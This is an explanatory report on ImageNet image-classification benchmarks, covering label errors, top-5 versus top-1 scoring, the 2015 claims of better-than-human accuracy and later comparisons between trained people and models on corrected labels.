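# Superhuman ImageNet accuracy and the failures of image classifiers under distribution shift

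## What ImageNet is and how its scores are counted

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labeled with the name of something in the picture. From 2010, a yearly contest used part of the collection to compare image classifiers, which are programs that take a photograph and return a name from a fixed list. The contest became the leading test of computer vision. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a classifier from Microsoft Research had an error of 4.94% on the contest's test photographs, against 5.1% for a person, and described it as the first to surpass human-level performance there. Other researchers later tested classifiers of the same kind on new photographs of the same sorts of things, and accuracy fell. Both findings can be true, and understanding how requires knowing where the photographs and labels came from and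 what counted as a right answer.

### Photographs, names and votes

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet by first taking category names from WordNet and then collecting photographs for them. WordNet is a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets from general to specific, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". It has around 80,000 noun sets, and the group, then at Princeton University, planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. They wanted to give computer vision a common problem with agreed measures, which it lacked, and to provide the far larger number of examples that learning methods needed. The 2009 paper covered 3.2 million images in 5,247 sets. By August 2014 the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 sets.

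To find candidates, the group sent each set's synonyms to several image search engines. They also added words from the set above (for "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The photo-sharing site Flickr was one of the sources. Only about one in ten results from the search engines of the time showed the right thing.

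So people had to check. Deng and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks. A worker saw a batch of candidate photographs together with the definition of one class and a link to its Wikipedia article, and marked the photographs that contained the thing. Nobody asked the workers what a photograph showed. They answered yes or no to a name that the search had already proposed, which is an easier question and leaves more room for agreement by default. (The share of workers who say yes to a given photograph and name is its selection frequency, which matters a good deal for a later attempt to rebuild the test set.)

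Several workers judged each photograph, and the number of votes depended on the class. When two workers said a photograph showed a cat and none disagreed, there was a 97% chance they were right. For Burmese cats the chance was only 83%, so that class needed more votes.

Checks of ImageNet's labels have found different error rates. When Deng and colleagues had an independent group check photographs from 80 sets of mammals and vehicles, 99.7% of the labels were right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the same accuracy for the contest's test images, based on five mistakes in a sample of 1,500. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), 20 specialists, including primate biologists and a zoo keeper, checked all 13,450 photographs of wild animals in the contest's validation set and judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. Of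 50 photographs labelled as the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, two were labelled correctly, and most of the others showed pet ferrets indoors.

The wild-animal errors alone come to about 1,650 photographs, or 3.3% of the whole validation set, which is roughly ten times the error rate that the earlier checks suggest. The most likely explanation is that the earlier checkers were not zoologists and made the same mistakes as the workers. Their lack of expertise hardly matters for a teapot or a minibus, but it matters a lot for reptiles, where the specialists rejected 27% of the labels.

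### The yearly challenge

The contest, in full the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used 1,000 of the classes. Russakovsky and her fellow organisers chose them so that no class was a subdivision of another, and in 2012 they replaced some classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. When researchers speak of a score "on ImageNet", they nearly always mean this 1,000-class version, which from 2012 had the following parts.

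| Part | Photographs | Per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | hidden |

Entrants trained their classifiers on the training photographs and used the validation photographs to check their progress. They then ran the finished classifiers on the test photographs and sent the answers to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels.

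Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that outside the contest, most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set. They also use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably. Most published ImageNet scores therefore come from photographs whose labels are public. The 4.94% result from 2015 is an exception, since it came from the hidden test set.

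### What a convolutional network learns

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a convolutional network, and by 2013 most entrants had switched to the same method. A photograph reaches such a network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each point of the picture. The grid passes through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. In a trained network the first filters typically respond to edges, later ones to arrangements of edges and then to parts of objects, and the last layer produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The filters consist of adjustable numbers (60 million in the Toronto network), which start out random and are set by training rather than by engineers. For each training photograph a program compares the network's scores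 with the label, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to change the numbers to reduce the error, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explain in *Deep Learning*. Because the label is the only guidance, training strengthens any pattern in the picture that helps to predict it, whether the pattern belongs to the object or to the background.

### Two ways of marking an answer

The class with the highest score is the model's first guess. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that first guess is the recorded label. The contest's main measure was more forgiving: it let a model name five classes per photograph and counted the answer as correct if the recorded label was among them. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose label is missing from the five:

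$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{\text{images whose label is not among the five guesses}}{\text{all test images}}$$

The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label, though it may show several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, nothing in the image indicates which one the label names, so it seems unfair to count "apple" as an error.

How good a model looks depends heavily on the measure. He and colleagues report that one of their smaller networks got its first guess wrong on 33.82% of images, while all five of its guesses were wrong on 13.34% of the same images.

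Allowing five guesses also gives models credit when they can't tell similar classes apart, which the organisers did not intend. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) give the example of ImageNet's five turtle classes: mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin. A model that can tell a turtle from anything else, but not one kind of turtle from another, can list all five classes for every turtle photograph. The list always includes the recorded label, so under top-5 the model is marked correct on all 500 turtle photographs in the test set. Under top-1, where only the first guess counts, it would be right about one time in five. The allowance is also uneven across classes, because five guesses cover every turtle class but only a small fraction of the 120 dog breeds.

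According to Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists, 31 of the 50 validation photographs labelled "mud turtle" (62%) show some other animal. A model that named those animals correctly would be marked wrong under top-1 scoring, while a list of the five turtle classes would still be marked correct under top-5.

Top-1 accuracy has the opposite fault of being too strict. One validation photograph shows a wedding party, with a gown and a groom in the foreground and a fence behind them. Its label is "picket fence", so the answer "gown" counts as an error. Shankar and colleagues prefer multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that human reviewers approve for the image. This report describes their experiment with it later.

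### What a test score estimates

In his lecture *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, which shares its title with the paper he wrote with Recht, Schmidt remarks that "there is nothing special about the 100k images in the ImageNet test set". They are used to estimate how a model will do on photographs that nobody has labelled yet, much as an opinion poll uses a sample to estimate the views of a population. If a test set $S$ is drawn at random from a source of photographs $D$, and nobody has adjusted the model to suit $S$, then the share of errors on the test set, $L_S$, will be close to $L_D$, the probability that the model errs on a random photograph from $D$. With 100,000 photographs and an error rate near 5%, $L_S$ will be within about 0.14 percentage points of $L_D$ 95% of the time.

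This high precision applies only to $D$. If the photographs that the model meets in use come from another source $D'$, the calculation puts no limit on how far the error there may differ from $L_S$. Similarly, a large, careful poll of one city can give an excellent estimate for that city without guaranteeing anything about the country. In machine learning, people routinely assume that a low test error will carry over to future cases, and Recht and colleagues say that this assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in the field.

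ImageNet's organisers collected new photographs by the same method as the training photographs and divided them at random between validation and test. This method selected only pictures that somebody chose to put online, that a search engine returned for the name of a class, and that a convincing majority of workers then approved. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in an average class the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, as expected when people photograph an object deliberately. The classes are also a particular selection. Luccioni and Rolnick found that, of the 25 classes that refer to a single species of bird, 60% are species that live in the United States, a country with 8.4% of the world's bird species. A high test score is strong evidence of accuracy on photographs like these, but much weaker evidence of accuracy on images from a robot's camera.

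### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data the model later receives. Suppose a company trains an app to name garden shrubs, using pictures that customers took in May and June, and measures 95% accuracy on other pictures from the same two months. That measurement is sound, but it gives almost no information about the app's accuracy in January, when the shrubs are bare.

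A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but not in the situations where people use the model. Suppose a supermarket installs a scale with a camera that distinguishes organic apples from ordinary ones. In every picture the manufacturer collected, the organic apples were in paper bags and the ordinary ones in plastic. A model that responds only to the bag will label all the training and test pictures correctly, but it will fail when the shop changes its packaging. More test pictures from the same collection would not expose the fault, because they would show the same bags.

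A shift in the data often exposes a shortcut the model has learned, by separating the shortcut from the label. But a drop in accuracy after a shift does not establish that the model relied on a shortcut. The shrub app may have correctly learned to use the shape of the leaves and still fail in January, because the shrubs have no leaves then.

In 2011 the contest's organisers added a task in which the model had to name the object and also draw a box around it that overlapped enough with the true box. Their stated purpose was to test whether models learned the look of the object "rather than its image context". In 2012 the Toronto network had a top-5 error of 16.4% on naming alone and 34.2% on naming and locating. The team used a separate component to predict the boxes, and a model can recognise a dog by its face and still draw the box badly, so the gap doesn't measure how often the network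 got the name from the background. Finding out what a classifier relies on requires pictures in which the object and the background suggest different names.

### Level and ranking

A table of test scores gives both levels and a ranking. A level is a model's absolute score, such as 80% top-1 accuracy, and the ranking is the order of the models by score. One can change without much change in the other. For example, model A might score 80% and model B 75%. If they score 70% and 65% on new photographs, both levels have dropped by ten percentage points but the ranking is the same. If they score 74% and 76%, the levels have changed much less, but the ranking has reversed, so anyone who chose A for its higher score would have done better with B.

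Within the contest, rankings were more stable than accuracy figures. Russakovsky and colleagues tried top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. The error rates differed, but the entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so the organisers chose top-5 error, the simplest. They scored the same photographs each time, so the result doesn't show whether rankings would hold on different photographs. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) claims more broadly that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures do not. He concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of such tests.

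If Hardt is right that rankings hold on new data, an engineer can use benchmark scores to choose between two designs without knowing how well either will do. A hospital that wants to know how many scans a system will misread needs more than a ranking. The comparison with people may also change on new data. If every model loses ten points on new photographs and people lose none, the models stay in the same order, but a model that was slightly ahead of a person is now well behind. Each later study of these classifiers therefore has to test both whether the scores hold on new data and whether the ranking of the models does.

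## The 2015 claims of better-than-human accuracy

Every claim in 2015 that a machine had beaten people on ImageNet relied on one person's result, Andrej Karpathy's top-5 error of 5.1%. Karpathy worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest, and around the end of August 2014 he labelled 1,500 of its test photographs himself. The result appears in a paper he co-authored with Russakovsky and colleagues. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, gives a more candid account of how he got it.

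### How Karpathy measured 5.1%

Google's network GoogLeNet had just won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%, and Karpathy wanted to know what a person would score on the same task. A person could make errors even though people had supplied the labels, because those people only had to accept or reject a name, and finding the right one among 1,000 is much harder.

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the full list of classes, each with 13 example photographs from the training set. The list grouped related classes together, and the user could search it by text. For each test photograph, the user clicked on five class names.

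Andrej Karpathy at first meant other people to do the labelling. He and his colleagues considered Mechanical Turk, then paid undergraduates, and then he held a labelling party for the experts in his laboratory. The task was too hard for them. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list from 1,000 classes to about 100, people kept missing classes and had error rates of 13% to 15%. He decided that training himself was the most efficient way to get close to the network's accuracy. He practised on 500 validation photographs and then labelled a random sample of 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, though a dog or a bird could take several minutes.

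Karpathy got 76 of the 1,500 photographs wrong (5.1%), and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong (6.8%). GoogLeNet's error rate on the full test set was very close to that, so the sample was about as hard as the full set.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 |

Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if Karpathy and the network were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large in his favour 2.2% of the time. Their formula is meant for two separate samples, but Karpathy and the network labelled the same photographs, so it slightly understates the evidence. The comparison depends only on the 118 photographs that one got right and the other got wrong. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and the network on 46. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to him about 1% of the time.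 So in 2014 there was fairly good evidence that one well-practised person was more accurate than the best network.

A second expert practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 (Karpathy's post gives 280). The expert got 12.0% of them wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% wrong. In about half of the expert's errors, the expert had never considered the right class.

The two annotators tended to make different mistakes. Of the 204 photographs that both labelled, Karpathy missed 11 and the second annotator missed 24, but both missed only five. If a photograph counts as correct whenever either person got it right, the error falls to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. A real pair could not count on that score, because they would have to know whose label was right when they disagreed. Still, it suggests that several people working together would do better than one.

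### Dog breeds and forgotten classes

Karpathy also sorted the errors by cause. He attributed 28 of his own 76 to fine distinctions among animals such as dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds, where GoogLeNet made only seven errors. Another 18 happened because he did not know that the right class was on the list. Four more came from the example pictures. If all 13 pictures of kelpies show black coats, for instance, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one. These 50 errors had more to do with his knowledge than his eyesight, and a zoologist who had memorized the list would have avoided most of them.

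GoogLeNet failed on pictures that Karpathy found easy. It missed about 22 photographs because the object was small or thin, such as a quill in someone's hand or an ant on a stem, and he missed none for that reason. Thirteen of its errors were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter, and about six were on paintings, plush toys, statues and other indirect depictions. Pictures with many objects accounted for 24 of the network's errors and 12 of his.

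Each of these causes affects the scores in proportion to how often such pictures appear in ImageNet. A test with more filtered photographs and drawings would probably have put the network much further behind the man, and one with more terriers would have put it ahead, even with the same man and network.

### Four records in one year

In February 2015 He and colleagues reported their 4.94% error rate. Their paper proposed a more flexible rule for how a network's units respond to negative inputs, and a better way to choose the random numbers with which a very deep network starts training. In *Batch Normalization*, released the same month, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported 4.82% for networks from Google. Their method rescales the inputs to a network's layers during training to keep them in a steady range, and it cut the number of training steps for one leading network by a factor of 14.

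The Chinese search company Baidu followed in May with an error rate of 4.58%, reported in *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015). The researchers had built a supercomputer with 144 graphics processors and trained on many copies of each photograph altered with colour casts, darkened edges and lens distortion. They opened the paper with the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov and wrote that history was repeating itself.

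On 10 December, the Microsoft group published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which presented residual networks. Some connections in these networks skip over layers, which makes it possible to train much deeper networks. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the paper's error rate as 3.57%. A single residual network with 152 layers had an error rate of 4.49% on the validation photographs, according to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

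| Date | Group | Best single network | Several networks combined | Lead over 5.1%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Microsoft | 5.71% | 4.94% | 0.16 |
| February 2015 | Google | 5.82% | 4.82% | 0.28 |
| May 2015 | Baidu | 5.40% | 4.58% | 0.52 |
| December 2015 | Microsoft | 4.49% | 3.57% | 1.53 |

The record figures all come from combining the outputs of several networks (six each for Microsoft's February result and for Baidu's). No single network in the table had an error rate below 5.1% until December, so for most of 2015 the comparison was between combined networks and one man working alone.

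Baidu's record was discredited within weeks. The contest's server limited each team to two submissions a week. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the limit allowed fewer than 50. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

The organisers said this mattered because a team that tests many nearly identical systems can report whichever happens to score best. The team can also use the test results to decide what to try next, which is what the validation photographs are for. Either practice can cause adaptive overfitting, in which repeatedly using the same test set to choose or tune models inflates the test score. Matthew Zeiler, the head of the AI company Clarifai, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was exactly why the contest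 kept a hidden test set. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) repeated his remark.

If the team had tested 200 equally good systems, each with a true error rate of 4.8%, their scores on 100,000 photographs would have had a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, and the best would have looked about 0.19 points better than it really was. This rough estimate is an upper limit, because similar systems make mostly the same mistakes. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, so this kind of luck probably can't explain all of it. The gain from letting test results guide the team's research is harder to estimate.

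The organisers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. Baidu apologised and added a note to the paper. The company later said that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu had dismissed Ren Wu, the paper's first author. The organisers' notice did not mention a withdrawal, although Slashdot's headline was *Baidu Forced To Withdraw Last Month's ImageNet Test Results* (2015).

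### How much a lead of 0.16 points is worth

A different 1,500 photographs would have given Karpathy a somewhat different score. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ photographs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.051 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 0.051 \pm 0.011$$

or 5.1% plus or minus 1.1 points. His long-run error on photographs like these could plausibly lie anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%, and the records of February and May all fall inside that range.

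Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three photographs in 1,500. If Karpathy and the combined networks had been equally accurate, sampling alone would have produced a gap at least that wide, in either direction, more than three-quarters of the time. To narrow his confidence interval to 0.16 points either way, Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 photographs, which would take about 1,200 hours at one a minute. The result behind the first claim of surpassing human performance therefore supports, at most, the conclusion that the networks matched Karpathy. The 3.57% error rate reported in December, however, is below the bottom of his interval, so the residual networks were very likely more accurate than he was on this measure.

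The interval accounts for chance in which photographs were selected, but not for which person was tested, which makes a much bigger difference. AI Impacts, a research group, had five people without special training try Karpathy's web page. Their top-5 error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%.

The year in which machines overtook people therefore depends on which people they are compared with. It was 2012 for the median of those five, when the Toronto network had an error of 16.4%. The 2013 winner, at 11.74%, was roughly level with the second Stanford annotator. For Karpathy it was 2015, and for a panel of specialists it may have been later still. In a note added to his post in February 2015, Karpathy estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. He wrote that human accuracy "lives on a tradeoff curve", on which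 more effort and expertise bring fewer errors, and he regarded his 5.1% as one point on it. When Shankar and colleagues later tested five trained people, only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of them.

### What the authors claimed and what became of it

Kaiming He and colleagues put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in their title, but they qualified the claim in the text. They explained that the human figure came from one trained annotator, who was given 13 examples per class and labeled a sample of 1,500 photographs. They also wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general".

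The results in "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" supported that caution. The system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, and it could name a coucal and a komondor where most people would say "bird" and "dog". But it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. Some of these pictures are not difficult for a person who understands the scene. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" also said that machines still made obvious errors, in cases trivial for people, on everyday categories such as the 20 in Pascal VOC, an older contest.

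Other descriptions were looser from the start. Ioffe and Szegedy used the plural when they wrote that their networks exceeded the accuracy of "human raters". Even the public version of Karpathy's labelling page credited the 5.1% to "our best annotators", although the only other annotator with a published score had an error of 12.0%. Slashdot quoted a Baidu scientist as boasting, "Our company is now leading the race in computer intelligence!" Baidu then led Google on ImageNet by a quarter of a percentage point.

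Later surveys and charts gave little explanation of where the human error rate came from. *The History Began from AlexNet* puts "human error for this task at 5%", without mentioning who was tested or on what sample. The ImageNet chart in the 2019 AI Index, Stanford's yearly compilation of data on AI, marked the first method to surpass human performance. AI Impacts was more careful. It used 5.1% as the error rate of a trained human and said classifiers beat it in 2015, but added that nobody knows what highly talented and trained people would score.

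The 2024 AI Index still listed image classification as a test on which AI had "surpassed human baselines" in 2015. Karlsson quotes this statement in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* to dispute it. An undated teaching chart with data up to 2023, *AI Performance Improvement Exceeds Moore's Law*, also shows machines passing "human-level performance (5.1% error)" by 2015. Machines did get below 5.1% error that year, and by December the gap was larger than sampling error can explain. But readers who don't know where the 5.1% comes from will take both sources as comparing machines with people in general, a reading He and colleagues had warned against in the paper that first made the claim.

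## Trained people against machines on corrected labels

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate depended on the scoring as well as his skill, since he had five guesses per photograph, marked against a single recorded label. Shankar and colleagues first corrected the labels, then tested five people, allowing them one guess per photograph. Correcting the labels took three months, and the test took 28 days.

### Photographs with several right answers

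An ImageNet label is usually the search term used to find the photograph, so it may name only one of several objects. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, each of which has its own class.

Classes also overlap. ImageNet defines a "tusker" as any animal with visible tusks, so a photograph of an African elephant with tusks has two correct names. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and so are "laptop" and "notebook". Some photographs don't show enough to determine the right label. One labelled "lakeshore" shows water and a shore, with nothing to indicate whether the water is a lake or the sea.

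*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 of the 50,000 validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, and that every copy has a different label from the original. The group had lists of acceptable labels for the originals of 331 copies, and 219 of those copies had a training label that was on the list.

Models have an advantage in guessing which of several right answers ImageNet recorded, because they train on photographs labelled by the same procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) estimated the size of this advantage by calculating, for each class, how often someone who picked at random among the correct names would match the recorded label. For "desktop computer" the figure was 29.9%, since most of those photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A leading classifier called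 Noisy Student matched the label 71.1% of the time. A person who knew nothing about ImageNet might well beat random picking too, for example by preferring "desktop computer" to "desk". But the best models beat it across most of the 253 ambiguous classes the paper examined, which suggests that they had learned patterns in the labelling as well as what the objects look like.

Multi-label accuracy removes this guessing. Reviewers give each photograph $i$ a set $L_i$ of all the class names they accept for it, and the single guess $p_i$ counts as correct if it is in the set:

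$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } p_i \in L_i}{\text{number of photographs}}$$

For the median model in Shankar and colleagues' collection, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 percentage points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy. The choice of metric hardly changed how the models ranked, but a comparison with people depends on the scores themselves.

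### Five people and 2,000 photographs

Three of the paper's authors, known as A, B and C, drew up the sets of acceptable names. They collected the first guesses of 72 models, published between 2012 and 2018, on 40,683 photographs. About half the photographs came from the ImageNet validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's procedure. The three authors judged all 182,597 distinct guesses and found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct name.

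A, B and C then stayed away from the data for six months. Two more authors, D and E, joined them, and all five trained on 3,000 other validation photographs. The training addressed the main causes of Karpathy's errors. They drilled on terriers, monkeys and stingrays with immediate feedback, and they had a searchable map of the classes and 100 example photographs per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. The group also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, and a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest breeds.

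For the test, each person labelled the same 2,000 photographs, 1,000 from each set, in shuffled order. They could consult the guide and the examples. The median time was 26 seconds per photograph, though one photograph took 40 minutes, and the median person spent 36 hours in total. Afterwards the group reviewed the people's answers too, because it had not yet judged whether names that no model had guessed were correct. Nobody could look up their own answers during this review, and the group mixed in guesses from models.

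| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
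| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

(ResNet-50 is a smaller relative of the network that won in December 2015. FixRes, the best model in the study, had trained on a billion Instagram photographs.)

On the original photographs, E beat FixRes by 1.8 points. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap that large 3.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that E is more accurate, since E was the best of five people. The result is much clearer on ImageNetV2, where even A, the least accurate person, scored higher than the best model.

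No person's score differed by as much as one point between the two sets, while all the models lost roughly five to eight. Each set had only 1,000 photographs, so these figures are compatible with a true drop of two or three points for any one person, but not with a drop as large as the models'. If the models had lost accuracy just because the new photographs were harder to name or had worse labels, people should have lost accuracy too.

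Most of the people's errors were on animals, and the gap between people and models was much wider on the 590 classes of objects. C made about five mistakes on the original photographs of objects and one on the new ones. FixRes was wrong on 5% of the original photographs and 11% of the new ones. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The 72 models all missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight.

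Shankar and colleagues also compared the people with the models of early 2015, when He and colleagues announced that they had surpassed human-level performance. With one guess per photograph and corrected labels, all five people beat those models by 3 to 9 points, so machines had not yet overtaken well-trained people when the first claims appeared. The five had practised on six times as many photographs as Karpathy, so the result doesn't contradict his score. But it does mean that his score and the top-5 measure understated how well people can do.

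An obvious weakness of the study is that the people tested were its authors. A, B and C had seen the test photographs and their labels before. Memory can't explain the main result, though, because D and E had not seen them, and both scored above FixRes on both sets. (D's lead on the original photographs was only 0.2 points.) An advantage from having written the answer key is harder to rule out. The five had agreed on the boundaries between classes, whereas the models had only the training labels. That could help people in borderline cases, although it could hardly produce a ten-point lead on photographs of objects. The scores also come from researchers who had studied the class list for months. Untrained people would do far worse, as AI Impacts' five volunteers did on Karpathy's test, and Shankar and colleagues left open whether such people would also keep their accuracy on ImageNetV2.

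### Smaller gains and remaining mistakes

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in the same year, with crowd workers instead of trained experts. They kept the old label wherever all their models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 photographs, five workers judged up to eight proposed names at a time. Seeing the names together helps because a worker who would accept "quill" on its own can notice that "feather boa" fits better. The group dropped 3,163 photographs that ended up with no label.

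Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Noisy Student, for example, was 10.1 points better than the 152-layer residual network of 2015 on the old labels and 5.8 points better on the new ones. Scores on the new labels start higher and have less room to rise, but the improvement is smaller in relative terms too. Noisy Student made 47% fewer errors than the older network by the old labels and 38% fewer by the new. Part of the apparent progress probably came from learning ImageNet's labelling habits.

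When Beyer and colleagues scored ImageNet's original labels against the new ones, the original labels were 90.0% accurate and Noisy Student's predictions were 90.6% accurate. By this measure, the model's predictions were slightly more reliable than the labels other researchers were still using to evaluate it.

The recent progress can still be real. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models by cause. It checks first for overlapping classes and missing labels, then for confusions between similar classes, then for other explanations, such as guessing "ski" from a ski mask and mountains. Any remaining error counts as a severe failure. Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, and severe failures fell faster than errors in general as models improved. The program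 gives each error the mildest explanation that fits, so it probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, but it does this for weak and strong models alike.

In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, five reviewers examined by hand all 676 apparent mistakes made by ViT-3B, a large Google model that had scored 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels. The model had labelled one car a taxi, though the car was yellow and had no taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found that the model was right. In the photograph that gave the paper its title, the model answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". Altogether, the reviewers found that 298 of the 676 answers were correct, unclear or graded against a bad label, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

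In 78% of the 378 real mistakes, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. But the reviewers rated about 40% of the mistakes as major, meaning a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model identified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. To track such failures, the group assembled a test of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. CoCa, the best of the newer models they then tried, got 42 right.

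The same paper updates the comparison with people, using revised labels for the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the human test. The best person (E) scored 97.4%, or about 26 mistakes, and a 2022 model called Greedy Soups scored 98.6%, or about 14. The model led because it did better on animals, scoring 98.4% to E's 95.4%. On objects, E was still ahead by about one photograph, 99.0% to 98.8%.

A model first passed the best of these trained people on fairly scored ImageNet photographs around 2022, seven years after the first claims of superhuman accuracy. This lead should be discounted somewhat, because the reviewers re-examined the models' mistakes but not E's. They also made the comparison only on the original photographs, not on ImageNetV2, where people had been furthest ahead.

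### Current models on corrected labels

The top score on ImageNet has barely changed since then. CoCa reached 91.0% top-1 accuracy in 2022. In August 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues) presented new labels for the whole validation set and tested ten models on them. The best, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new.

Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object a viewer would notice at once and named all the classes it belonged to. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including the labels of the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs had more than one correct label. That is nearly twice the share that Shankar and colleagues found, because the annotators at first tried to label everything visible, down to objects a few dozen pixels wide.

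The ten models include multimodal language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. The scores below exclude the photographs with no valid class.

| Model | Training | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's own labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet's own labels | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP2-g | matching pictures to text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
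| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% |

EVA-02's 91.4% and Greedy Soups' 98.6% come from different sets of labels, so the lower score doesn't mean that models have got worse. EVA-02's score also can't be compared with E's 97.4%, because nobody has yet tested people against the 2026 labels.

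On photographs that show a single class, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time when the annotators confirmed the old label and 36% of the time when they replaced it. GPT-5.4, which is much weaker overall, was right on 46% of the photographs with replaced labels. The most likely explanation is that models trained on ImageNet's labels learned the mistakes in them. This would also explain why correcting the labels barely raised EVA-02's accuracy but raised the language models' by five or six points.

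Multi-label scoring can also be generous, because a model can name any of several objects in a cluttered photograph and be marked correct. Volkov and colleagues checked this by cutting out pieces that contain exactly one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy on these was 77.8%, slightly below SigLIP2-g's 78.9%. Lower accuracy was expected, since many of the cut-out objects are small or marginal ones that the original test did not cover. The reversed order is more interesting, because training on ImageNet's labels no longer gave EVA-02 a lead when there was only one object to name.

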